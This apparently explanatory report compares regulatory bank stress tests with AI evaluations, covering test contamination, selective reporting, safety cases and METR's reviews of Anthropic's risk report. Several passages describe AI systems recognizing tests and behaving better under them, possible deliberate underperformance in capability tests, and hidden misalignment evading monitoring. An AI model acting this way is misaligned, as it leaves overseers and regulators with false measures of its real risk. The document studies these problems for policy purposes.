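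Banks can also come to hold similar assets. *The Impact of Regulatory Stress Tests on Banks' Portfolio Similarity* (Bräuning and Fillat, 2025) finds that the largest American banks' portfolios have grown more similar since 2012, as banks cut back on loans that do badly in the test. A bank can do this without seeing the test's equations, because its results show which loans those are.

In Europe, researchers found the opposite. *Gaming the test?* (Cuzzola, Barbieri and Hałaj) compares banks in the EU-wide tests of 2021 and 2023 with similar banks outside them. Slides on the study (Barbieri, Cuzzola and Halaj, 2025) report that the tested banks' portfolios became less similar around the tests. The EU test relies on the banks' own models, which may give them less reason to hold the same loans, but the European study also covers a much shorter period. It does find another kind of gaming, in which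 banks improved their CET1 ratios shortly before a test, especially the banks that went on to do badly in it.

### Leaked questions and selective reporting in AI tests

An AI system can learn the answers to a test without anyone intending it. Developers train their systems on huge amounts of text from the internet, which may include the test questions. Researchers call this contamination. If a system correctly answers every leaked question, its score will be:

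Score = share leaked + (1 − share leaked) × success rate on new questions

A system that can solve 60 percent of new tasks will score 68 percent if a fifth of the test has leaked.

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang et al., 2024) measured the effect with about 1,200 new problems written to match a well-known published set. Some systems did up to 8 percent worse on the new problems, though the leading ones did about equally well on both. Systems that could more easily reproduce the old problems tended to have larger drops, which suggests memorization.

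Contamination has since affected leading systems too. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test of software repair, after finding that leading systems, including its competitors', could reproduce the original solutions or other details of some tasks. It also found faulty grading in many of the tasks that systems still failed. Publishing the test had led to the contamination, but it had also allowed people to find the grading faults.

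Contamination makes a system look more dangerous than it is in a test of dangerous abilities, so the regulator will be too cautious. In a safeguard evaluation, it makes the system look safer than it is. Suppose a developer trains its system on a published list of forbidden requests, and the system then refuses 99 percent of the requests on the list but only 80 percent of new ones. A regulator relying on the test would conclude that one harmful request in 100 gets through, when the true figure for new requests is one in five.

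Training for a known test can be legitimate. A regulator wants developers to teach their systems to refuse requests for help with weapons, just as a bank regulator wants banks to reduce their late loans. Training becomes a problem when it improves the score more than the behavior, as when pooling let a bank reduce its projected losses by more than its true losses.

Developers can also run a test many times and publish only the best result. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that Meta had privately tried 27 versions on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two anonymous systems and vote for the better one, before it released Llama 4. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores had random errors with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best score would on average be about 4 points too high.

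A bank can't do this with the supervisory test, because the Fed runs it and publishes the result. An AI regulator could prevent it by running the test itself or by requiring developers to register every attempt in advance. For dangerous abilities, it would also have to watch for developers who publish their lowest score, which they could get by putting less effort into elicitation.

### AI systems that recognize a test

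The Fed's projection of losses on a mortgage doesn't affect the mortgage, because the borrower doesn't know about the projection and will repay or default for other reasons. A bank's managers do react to the test, but they do so beforehand by buying and selling assets, which shows up in the accounts. An AI system may react during the test itself, possibly without its developer knowing.

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) tested whether AI systems could tell test transcripts from records of real use. The score was the chance that a system would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 50 percent. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83 percent, and a group of people scored 92 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the frontier, so its score is little evidence of how well the newest systems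 would do. The experiment also asked the systems directly, and a system that can recognize a test when asked may not think about it otherwise.

There is evidence that AI systems behave differently when they recognize a test. Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, trained OpenAI's o3 not to act covertly, for example by hiding information from its users. Covert actions fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert behavior. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for AI systems to distinguish tests from real use.

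A simple formula shows how far this can distort a result:

Measured rate = share recognized × rate when recognized + (1 − share recognized) × rate in real use

Suppose a system behaves harmfully in 5 percent of cases in real use, recognizes 80 percent of tests, and never misbehaves when it recognizes one. The tester will measure a rate of 1 percent, and running more tests will only make the tester more certain of that wrong figure. To correct it, the tester has to know how often the system recognizes a test, and a small error in that estimate can greatly change the result. If the system recognizes 90 percent of tests instead of 80, a measured rate of 1 percent means a rate of 10 percent in real use.

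The distortion can also go the other way. A system that concludes nothing around it is real may take risks it would avoid in ordinary use. In a capability evaluation, a system might do worse than it could, and the tester would have to find out whether it lacked the ability or had not tried.

An AI system may learn to behave well only in situations that resemble tests, even if its developer has no bad intentions, because training rewards good behavior in those situations. Penalties for cheating can discourage a developer from training on leaked questions, but they will not remove a habit that the developer never meant to create and may not have detected.

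### Ways to publish part of a test

A regulator doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. Four compromises deal with different parts of the problem:

| Remedy | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the method but hold back the questions | Developers can criticize the rules without learning the answers | Nobody outside can find a faulty question |
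| Change the tasks regularly | Leaked questions soon lose their value | Results are harder to compare over time |
| Publish the questions after use | Developers can check their results and appeal | The regulator must keep writing new questions |
| Let accredited outsiders inspect the secret questions | Someone independent can find errors | The inspectors may miss what the regulator missed |

Publishing the method means telling developers which abilities the test covers, how testers grade the tasks, what computing budget they allow and what score leads to restrictions. The Fed proposes something similar for trading losses. It would choose one date from a twelve-month period, apply the market shock to the positions each bank held on that date, and normally tell the banks the date only after the period had ended. A bank would know how the Fed calculates its losses but could not tidy up its portfolio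 for a single day, the way the European banks seem to have done with their capital ratios.

Test questions are harder to keep secret than the test date. If a system runs on its developer's servers, the developer can record every question the testers send. The regulator would have to get a binding promise from the developer not to keep or train on those records, or run the system on computers the developer cannot monitor.

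Changing the tasks limits the damage from a leak. AI testers can keep the results comparable by running an old system on both sets of tasks. If last year's system scores 50 percent on the old tasks and 40 percent on the new ones, the new test is about 10 points harder for that system. This works only if the system had not been exposed to the old tasks. The regulator must also keep access to old systems, which developers often withdraw.

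Publishing the test after use would help most with appeals. A developer that scored 61 percent against a limit of 60 could look for a wrongly graded task, much as Goldman Sachs found one-time costs in its projected expenses. But good tasks are expensive to build, and publishing the details of a network like Zero Energy after one round would make it much less useful for testing the next developer. Some questions, such as how to make pathogens, are too dangerous to publish at all.

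Accredited inspectors could examine the questions, the grading and the full records of each run, then tell a developer whether its complaint was justified without revealing the test. The Fed has used outside experts in a similar way. Bernanke described a Model Validation Council that advised it on models the public could not see, but one former member said the council never discussed interest-rate risk. Inspectors therefore need permission to ask what the test leaves out as well as whether its calculations are right. They also need to be independent of both the regulator and the developers, and most people with the necessary skills have worked for one or the other.

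All four remedies protect the questions from developers, but a system can still detect that it is being tested, even on a question it has never seen, if the setting looks artificial. Testers can make the setting more realistic, for example by basing tasks on records of ordinary use. They can also compare the system's behavior in the test with its behavior with real users. The developer holds most records of ordinary use, so a regulator needs access to them to make this comparison, with protection for users' privacy.

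## Arrangements that combine a common test with firm-specific ones

A bank supervisor knows less about a bank than the bank does, and a regulator who needs an AI developer's records is in the same position. The Fed collects the data and does the modeling itself. Other regulators let the banks do some of the modeling and then check it. This makes the test fit each bank better, but it also gives the bank more chances to understate its losses.

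### The European test

The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency that writes common rules for bank supervision, organizes a stress test every two years. Every bank faces the same hypothetical three-year recession, but each projects its losses with its own models. The EBA limits their assumptions. For example, banks must assume their balance sheets stay the same size, as in the Fed's test. Supervisors then check the projections. The European Central Bank (ECB) does this for the largest eurozone banks, comparing each bank's figures with results from the ECB's own models and with other banks' figures. If a projection looks too optimistic, the ECB asks the bank to justify or revise it.

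Under this system, Citizens Financial could have put its loss-sharing agreements into its own projection and defended them to a supervisor, even if no other bank had similar contracts. Banks that keep their own models also have less reason to copy the supervisor's, which reduces the danger of a model monoculture.

But a bank can also change its models to get a better result. In *Modeling Your Stress Away*, Niepmann and Stebunovs compared the 2014 and 2016 tests. The banks whose projected losses would have risen most under the 2016 scenario also reduced those losses most by changing their models. Banks may have good reasons to improve their models, but it is hard to see why those reasons would be strongest at these banks.

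Europe's early tests had worse failures. Irish banks passed in July 2010, and Ireland needed an international rescue that November. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, passed in July 2011 and collapsed in October. These failures are weaker evidence against banks' own models, because neither scenario included what investors feared, a default by a eurozone government. The EBA has since taken over some of the modeling. It began projecting banks' fee income centrally in 2023 and their net interest income in 2025.

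Letting banks do the modeling doesn't seem to save supervisors work. Hrung and Rothenberg (2023), in *Comparative stress testing in the U.S. and Switzerland*, cite Bank for International Settlements estimates that the EU's test took the equivalent of more than 300 full-time supervisory staff, and the American test just over 40. The EU's test covers many countries, so its method isn't the only reason for the difference. But supervisors still have to check dozens of banks' models, and the EU figure excludes the banks' own staff.

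### Britain and Switzerland

The Bank of England also asks banks for projections, but it uses them as one input. It compares them with the results of its own models and uses its own judgment to set the final figures. A bank therefore gains less from an optimistic projection than it would if that projection were final. In 2024 the Bank of England ran a smaller exercise with its own models and without projections from the banks.

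The Fed puts its projected fall in a bank's capital ratio straight into the formula that sets the bank's capital requirement. The Bank of England and the ECB use their test results to help them judge how much extra capital a bank needs. The Systemic Risk Centre notes that neither publishes its models in as much detail as the Fed now does, or explains much about how it gets from a test result to a capital requirement. This freedom lets a supervisor take account of a bank's unusual business. But a bank that disagrees with its requirement can't recalculate it from a formula, and outsiders can't tell whether similar banks were treated similarly.

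Switzerland uses both methods. The central bank applies its own models to banks' data, while the financial regulator, FINMA, gives the largest banks a scenario and has them calculate the results. Hrung and Rothenberg say that about four supervisory staff work on both tests. They work for the American Bankers Association, one of the groups that sued the Fed for more transparency, and they criticize FINMA for publishing neither its scenarios nor its results.

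Credit Suisse presumably passed both Swiss tests. Shortly before the bank collapsed in March 2023, FINMA announced that it met its capital and liquidity requirements. The collapse does not prove that the tests were wrong, because a capital test is not designed to predict when customers will lose faith in a bank. But FINMA kept the results secret, so nobody outside can check whether four people were enough.

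### Company-run tests and the Fed's qualitative review

Company-run stress tests in the United States don't set capital requirements, and the banks usually project smaller loan losses than the Fed does. Judge argues in her paper comparing bank and AI testing that the main value of these tests is to show how well a bank understands itself. The Systemic Risk Centre adds that the scenarios banks design show what each bank fears most. A supervisor can then combine the banks' answers and look for dangers that its own scenario missed.

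A reverse stress test takes this further by fixing the loss and having the bank work out how it could happen. For its 2026 test of geopolitical risk, the ECB asked banks for plausible events that would reduce their CET1 ratio by three percentage points. A bank with large loans in Asia might describe a blockade, while a bank with old computer systems might describe a cyberattack. The answers are useful for finding risks but a poor basis for capital requirements, since the test sets the same three-point loss for every bank.

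The Fed once gave the banks' own planning much more weight. From 2011, it reviewed how each large bank identified its risks, built its models and decided how much capital it needed. It could block a bank's dividends for poor planning, even if the bank had enough capital under the supervisory models. In 2014 it objected to five banks' plans. Zions had too little capital under those models, while the other four, including Citigroup and the bank that later became Citizens Financial, failed on the quality of their planning.

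Those four would have passed a test based on a single supervisory model. But banks complained that the review was subjective, and it is harder for a bank to disprove a judgment that its planning is weak than to show that a number is wrong. The Fed gave up this power to object when it introduced the stress capital buffer in 2020. According to Barr, it now assesses capital planning as part of ordinary supervision.

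### Internal models and the output floor

The same disagreement over who should do the modeling affects risk-weighted assets, the denominator of the capital ratio. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank capital, has let large banks calculate their own risk weights since the 2000s if their supervisor approves the models. A bank with unusually safe mortgages can then hold less capital against them.

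In 2013, the Basel Committee gave 32 large banks the same hypothetical loans and compared the risk weights their models calculated. Most were fairly close, but at the extremes, the differences could move a capital ratio of 10 percent up or down by as much as 2 percentage points. The Fed's common parameters prevent this unequal treatment.

There is evidence that banks shade their estimates in their own favor, though honest disagreement could also explain such a spread. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German loans and found that banks systematically underreported risk in these models, especially where they had more to gain from it. The ECB later carried out about 200 investigations of internal models at 65 banks. These ended in 2021 and added about €275 billion to the banks' risk-weighted assets.

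In 2017 the Basel Committee agreed on a limit called the output floor. A bank can still use its own models, but its total risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5 percent of what the standard risk weights would give. The EU is phasing the floor in until 2030. Suppose the standard weights give a bank $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, and the bank must hold capital worth 7 percent:

| Bank's own estimate ($ billion) | Amount that counts ($ billion) | Capital required ($ billion) |
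|---|---|---|
| 90 | 90 | 6.3 |
| 72.5 | 72.5 | 5.1 |
| 50 | 72.5 | 5.1 |

A bank gains nothing by lowering its estimate from the $72.5 billion floor to $50 billion, but a bank at $90 billion can still save $1.2 billion of capital by lowering its estimate to the floor, whether or not its loans have become safer. The floor also treats an honest bank with very safe loans the same as one that has understated its risks. Once a bank reaches the floor, its requirement depends only on the standard weights, so it faces a common rule again.

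### Barr's proposal to separate the test from capital requirements

Barr thinks the Fed uses the stress test for two incompatible purposes. A capital requirement should be predictable and open to public comment, while a test for hidden weaknesses should be flexible and somewhat surprising. In a September 2025 speech, he proposed separating the two purposes.

The Fed would continue to test the banks and publish each one's results, but it would set their buffers by regulation instead of by a formula that uses those results. Most banks that are not global systemically important banks would have a buffer of 2.5 percent, the current minimum. Systemically important banks with large trading businesses would need more, probably through a requirement tied to their trading risks. If later stress tests showed that these fixed requirements were regularly too high or too low, the Fed would change them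 after public comment.

Barr argues that the Fed would no longer have a legal reason to publish its supervisory models for comment, because the models would not determine any bank's legal requirement. The Fed could then update them quickly, use several scenarios, and avoid one-sided comments from banks, which he expects would weaken the test.

A month later, in a Federal Reserve statement, Barr estimated that the new supervisory models for credit, market and operational risk would have raised projected capital ratios by about one percentage point, or $115 billion, in the 2024 or 2025 test. The Fed expected its new revenue models to offset most of this increase, but he doubted they would. His figures suggest that the Fed was becoming more lenient. They aren't evidence that public comment caused this, because the Fed had proposed the models before anyone commented on them.

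Barr admits that the separation would make requirements less suited to individual banks. Based on the 2026 results, the present formula would give First Citizens a buffer of at least 4.5 percent and DB USA one of at least 8.2 percent. Neither is a systemically important bank in its own right, so both might get 2.5 percent under Barr's plan. He would deal with such cases by letting the Fed order an individual bank to hold more capital, based on its supervisors' judgment as well as the test. He wants the Fed to do this only in exceptional cases. If the Fed did it often, the arguments over secret models and unequal treatment would return.

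Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute called the proposal "poor policy" and inconsistent with the law and with the Fed's commitments to a federal court, Banking Dive reported. Her objection about the court commitments is easier to support than her objection about the law. Congress required the tests but not their link to the buffer, so it is not obvious that removing the link would break the law. But the Fed had told the court that it intended to publish the models and seek comment, as PwC's *Our Take* (2025) explains. The September 2026 rules followed that course, as does the Fed's consultation on noninterest income, which seeks a better fit within the common model.

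A common test can also fit different banks better if it has more scenarios. Sarin and Schuermann, whose work the Systemic Risk Centre cites, suggest using three to five and averaging the two that hurt each bank most:

| | Deep recession | Rising interest rates | Market crash | Average of the two worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank A's fall in CET1 ratio | 4 points | 1 point | 2 points | 3 points |
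| Bank B's fall in CET1 ratio | 1 point | 5 points | 2 points | 3.5 points |

In this invented example, a test that used only the recession scenario would make Bank B look much safer than Bank A. With three scenarios, the regulator finds each bank's weakness without using either bank's models, and two banks with the same portfolio still get the same result.

### A common minimum test and a safety case

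A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer writes it, much as a European bank produces its own stress projections. It can cover features that a common test would miss, such as how the developer monitors its staff or how it trained the system.

A regulator could use the common test to decide which systems need a firm-specific assessment. A developer could release a system without further proof if it scored below 60 percent on a set of hacking tasks, but would have to write a safety case if it scored higher. The exact limit would matter less than it would if a high score led to a ban, since the developer of a system that scored 61 percent would have more work to do but could still release it. However, the regulator would have to guard against weak elicitation, since a low score would spare the developer from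 writing a safety case.

The common test could also serve as a floor. For example, every developer might have to show that its safeguards stop 95 percent of a secret set of harmful requests, no matter how persuasive its safety case was. Like the output floor, this would limit how far a weak argument could lower the standard, but a developer could still exaggerate about anything the floor did not cover.

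Neither version exists in law yet, though the EU and California already require developers to assess their own systems. METR, an independent evaluator, has tried something close to a common assessment. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the risk from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same month. All four developers took part voluntarily.

Safety cases are hard to compare. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, argues that developers' present claims are too general for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra thinks the field needs common technical standards but doesn't yet know enough to write them. A supervisor can compare banks' loss estimates, even though they may be wrong, because they are all in dollars. But if one developer calls its risk "low" and another calls its risk "very low," the two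 assessments may differ only in wording.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), released in August, comes closest of any 2026 document to a safety case for a whole company. It covers the systems Anthropic had by mid-July, including Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developer did not intend, as low. In February it had called the risk very low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

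Anthropic's argument has eight claims. The main ones are that its systems probably can't do much harm without anyone noticing, that they are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment that affects all their behavior, and that its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if the systems did have some kinds of misalignment. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For instance, its systems might be better at hiding their actions, or recognize tests more often, than it believes.

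Anthropic supports its claim about hidden misalignment with four arguments, based on its experience with earlier systems, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the way it trained the new systems, and its tests of them. It says that each argument makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely," and concludes from all four that it is "very unlikely." This is sound if the arguments are independent. Suppose a reader starts with even odds of hidden misalignment, and each argument halves them. Four independent arguments reduce the odds to 1 to 16, a probability of about 6 percent. But if all four depend on the same assumption, such as that the systems behave naturally in tests, together they may lower the odds little more than one argument would, which would leave the probability near 33 percent.

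Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They read the internal version of Anthropic's report, which included material missing from the public version, but they had no other inside information and describe their review as relatively lightweight. They were like a bank examiner who has the bank's confidential stress test but not its loan files.

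They agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the systems' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

This disagreement matters more for the next system than for the present one. In the following invented example, a developer and a reviewer multiply three probabilities to estimate the risk of a catastrophe:

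| | Developer | Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| The system is severely misaligned | 2% | 20% |
| It is able to cause a catastrophe | 1% | 1% |
| The safeguards fail to stop it | 20% | 50% |
| Risk from the present system | 0.004% | 0.1% |
| Risk if the next system's ability rises to 50% | 0.2% | 5% |

The developer and the reviewer might both call the present risk low. If the next system is more capable, the developer's estimate might stay well below 1 percent while the reviewer's rises to 5 percent. A regulator who recorded only that they agreed on the first system would have no warning of this disagreement.

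Anthropic left some examples out of the public version, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers can't judge whether the examples justified that view. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove any part of it. It did neither, and METR made only small changes in response to its comments.

### Access, redactions and independence

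In November, METR published two more assessments, for which Anthropic had given it much more inside information. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's systems had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic had set this threshold itself and had revised it since its previous risk report, whereas a bank may not change its minimum capital ratio in the document that shows whether it has met it.

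The reviewer's greater access did not give the public more evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep out information "that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence. Anthropic's reason is plausible, but it conflicts with Cotra's case for publication. She wants developers to publish enough detail for competitors to copy and test each other's safety practices, and some of that detail could also help them build more capable systems.

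A reviewer without legal power can still improve a safety case. When METR (2026) reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February report, it found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic prepared a revised version, and METR issued a second review to go with it. Anthropic had to defend its own argument, so a gap in the evidence counted against it, whereas when a bank requests reconsideration, the Fed defends its calculation against the bank's challenge.

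In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Like Karpf, Gyges criticizes Amodei's comparison with bank supervision, objecting that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules on auditors' independence would probably disqualify it.

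METR's published criticisms are evidence that it is willing to disagree with Anthropic, but it had no authority to make Anthropic change anything. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. One is that Anthropic's safety policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risk is acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. Under such a policy, the developer decides what happens if its safety case fails. By contrast, when the Fed rejected Citigroup's capital plan in 2014, Citigroup could not raise its dividend.

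Even so, a developer's own report can reveal things that a common test would not cover. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed that the filters it uses to block help with biological weapons had been off for its contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. According to The Next Web, there were 133 million of these conversations. Testers who used the public version during those months would have found the filters working.

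### Comparability, cost and appeal

The table rates the arrangements on five criteria. The ratings are rough, especially for the AI arrangement, which no government has tried.

| Arrangement | Comparability | Fit to the firm | Room for gaming | Cost to the regulator | Ease of appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fed's supervisory models | High | Low for unusual firms | Moderate, and higher once published | Moderate | Formal procedure, but few successes |
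| EU test with banks' own models | Moderate | High | High | High | Bank can argue before the result is final |
| Bank of England's mix | Moderate | High | Moderate | Moderate | Hard, because judgment decides |
| Internal models with an output floor | Low above the floor, high at it | High above the floor | High above the floor | High | Bank can argue when it seeks approval |
| Barr's separation | High | Low, apart from individual orders | Low | Moderate | Little to appeal, apart from individual orders |
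| Common AI test with a safety case | High for the test, low for the safety case | High | Moderate for the test, high for the safety case | High | No procedure yet |

A developer can appeal a test score by pointing to a wrongly graded task, but if a regulator finds its safety case unconvincing, there may be no error to correct. The developer would need to know which claim failed and what evidence would be enough. The European procedure partly addresses this, because a bank learns which projections the supervisor doubts while it can still defend or revise them.

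### Published comparisons of bank and AI testing

Judge wrote her comparison for Microsoft, which has an interest in how governments test AI. Her account of bank testing is cautious and stresses that its benefits depend on the conditions under which regulators run the tests. In ordinary times, a bank that does badly can usually repair its capital by paying its shareholders less. An AI developer sometimes has a similarly simple remedy, such as the new classifier that Anthropic added to Fable 5. But if a system has hidden aims, nobody may know how to remove them. A regulator might then hesitate to publish the result, as Judge says bank regulators do when they can't contain the damage.

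Others who draw lessons for AI from banking claim that banks have not substantially gamed their stress tests, and there is some support for this. The Fed's tests have forced large banks to hold more capital, and a study by Schneider and co-authors found no sign that the tests were easier on the largest banks. That finding is evidence against favoritism, but a bank that receives no favors could still arrange its portfolio to suit the test.

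Other evidence suggests that banks gamed the tests. Cornett and co-authors found that, up to 2013, tested banks paid out less to shareholders than other banks in the quarter before a test and more at other times. European banks raised their capital ratios shortly before their tests. Barr describes a more expensive trick from the late 2010s, when some American banks bought short-term contracts that would pay out in a recession like the one in the Fed's scenario. The contracts were still cheap, because investors thought such a recession very unlikely.

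Suppose a bank pays $20 million for a contract that pays $2 billion if share prices halve within three months. The Fed's scenario includes such a fall, so the contract reduces the bank's projected losses by almost $2 billion. In a real recession that developed over two years, the contract might expire before prices had fallen far enough, and by then a new one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Barr says hedges like this cut some banks' projected losses by billions without giving them credible protection.

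The banks used these hedges when they knew the scenario's general shape but not the Fed's full equations. Their behavior during the years of secrecy is therefore weak evidence of how much banks will game a published test, and some gaming may have gone unnoticed. Supervisors eventually dealt with the hedges by examining what the banks were doing. A regulator of AI developers would need similar access to the companies to do the same.
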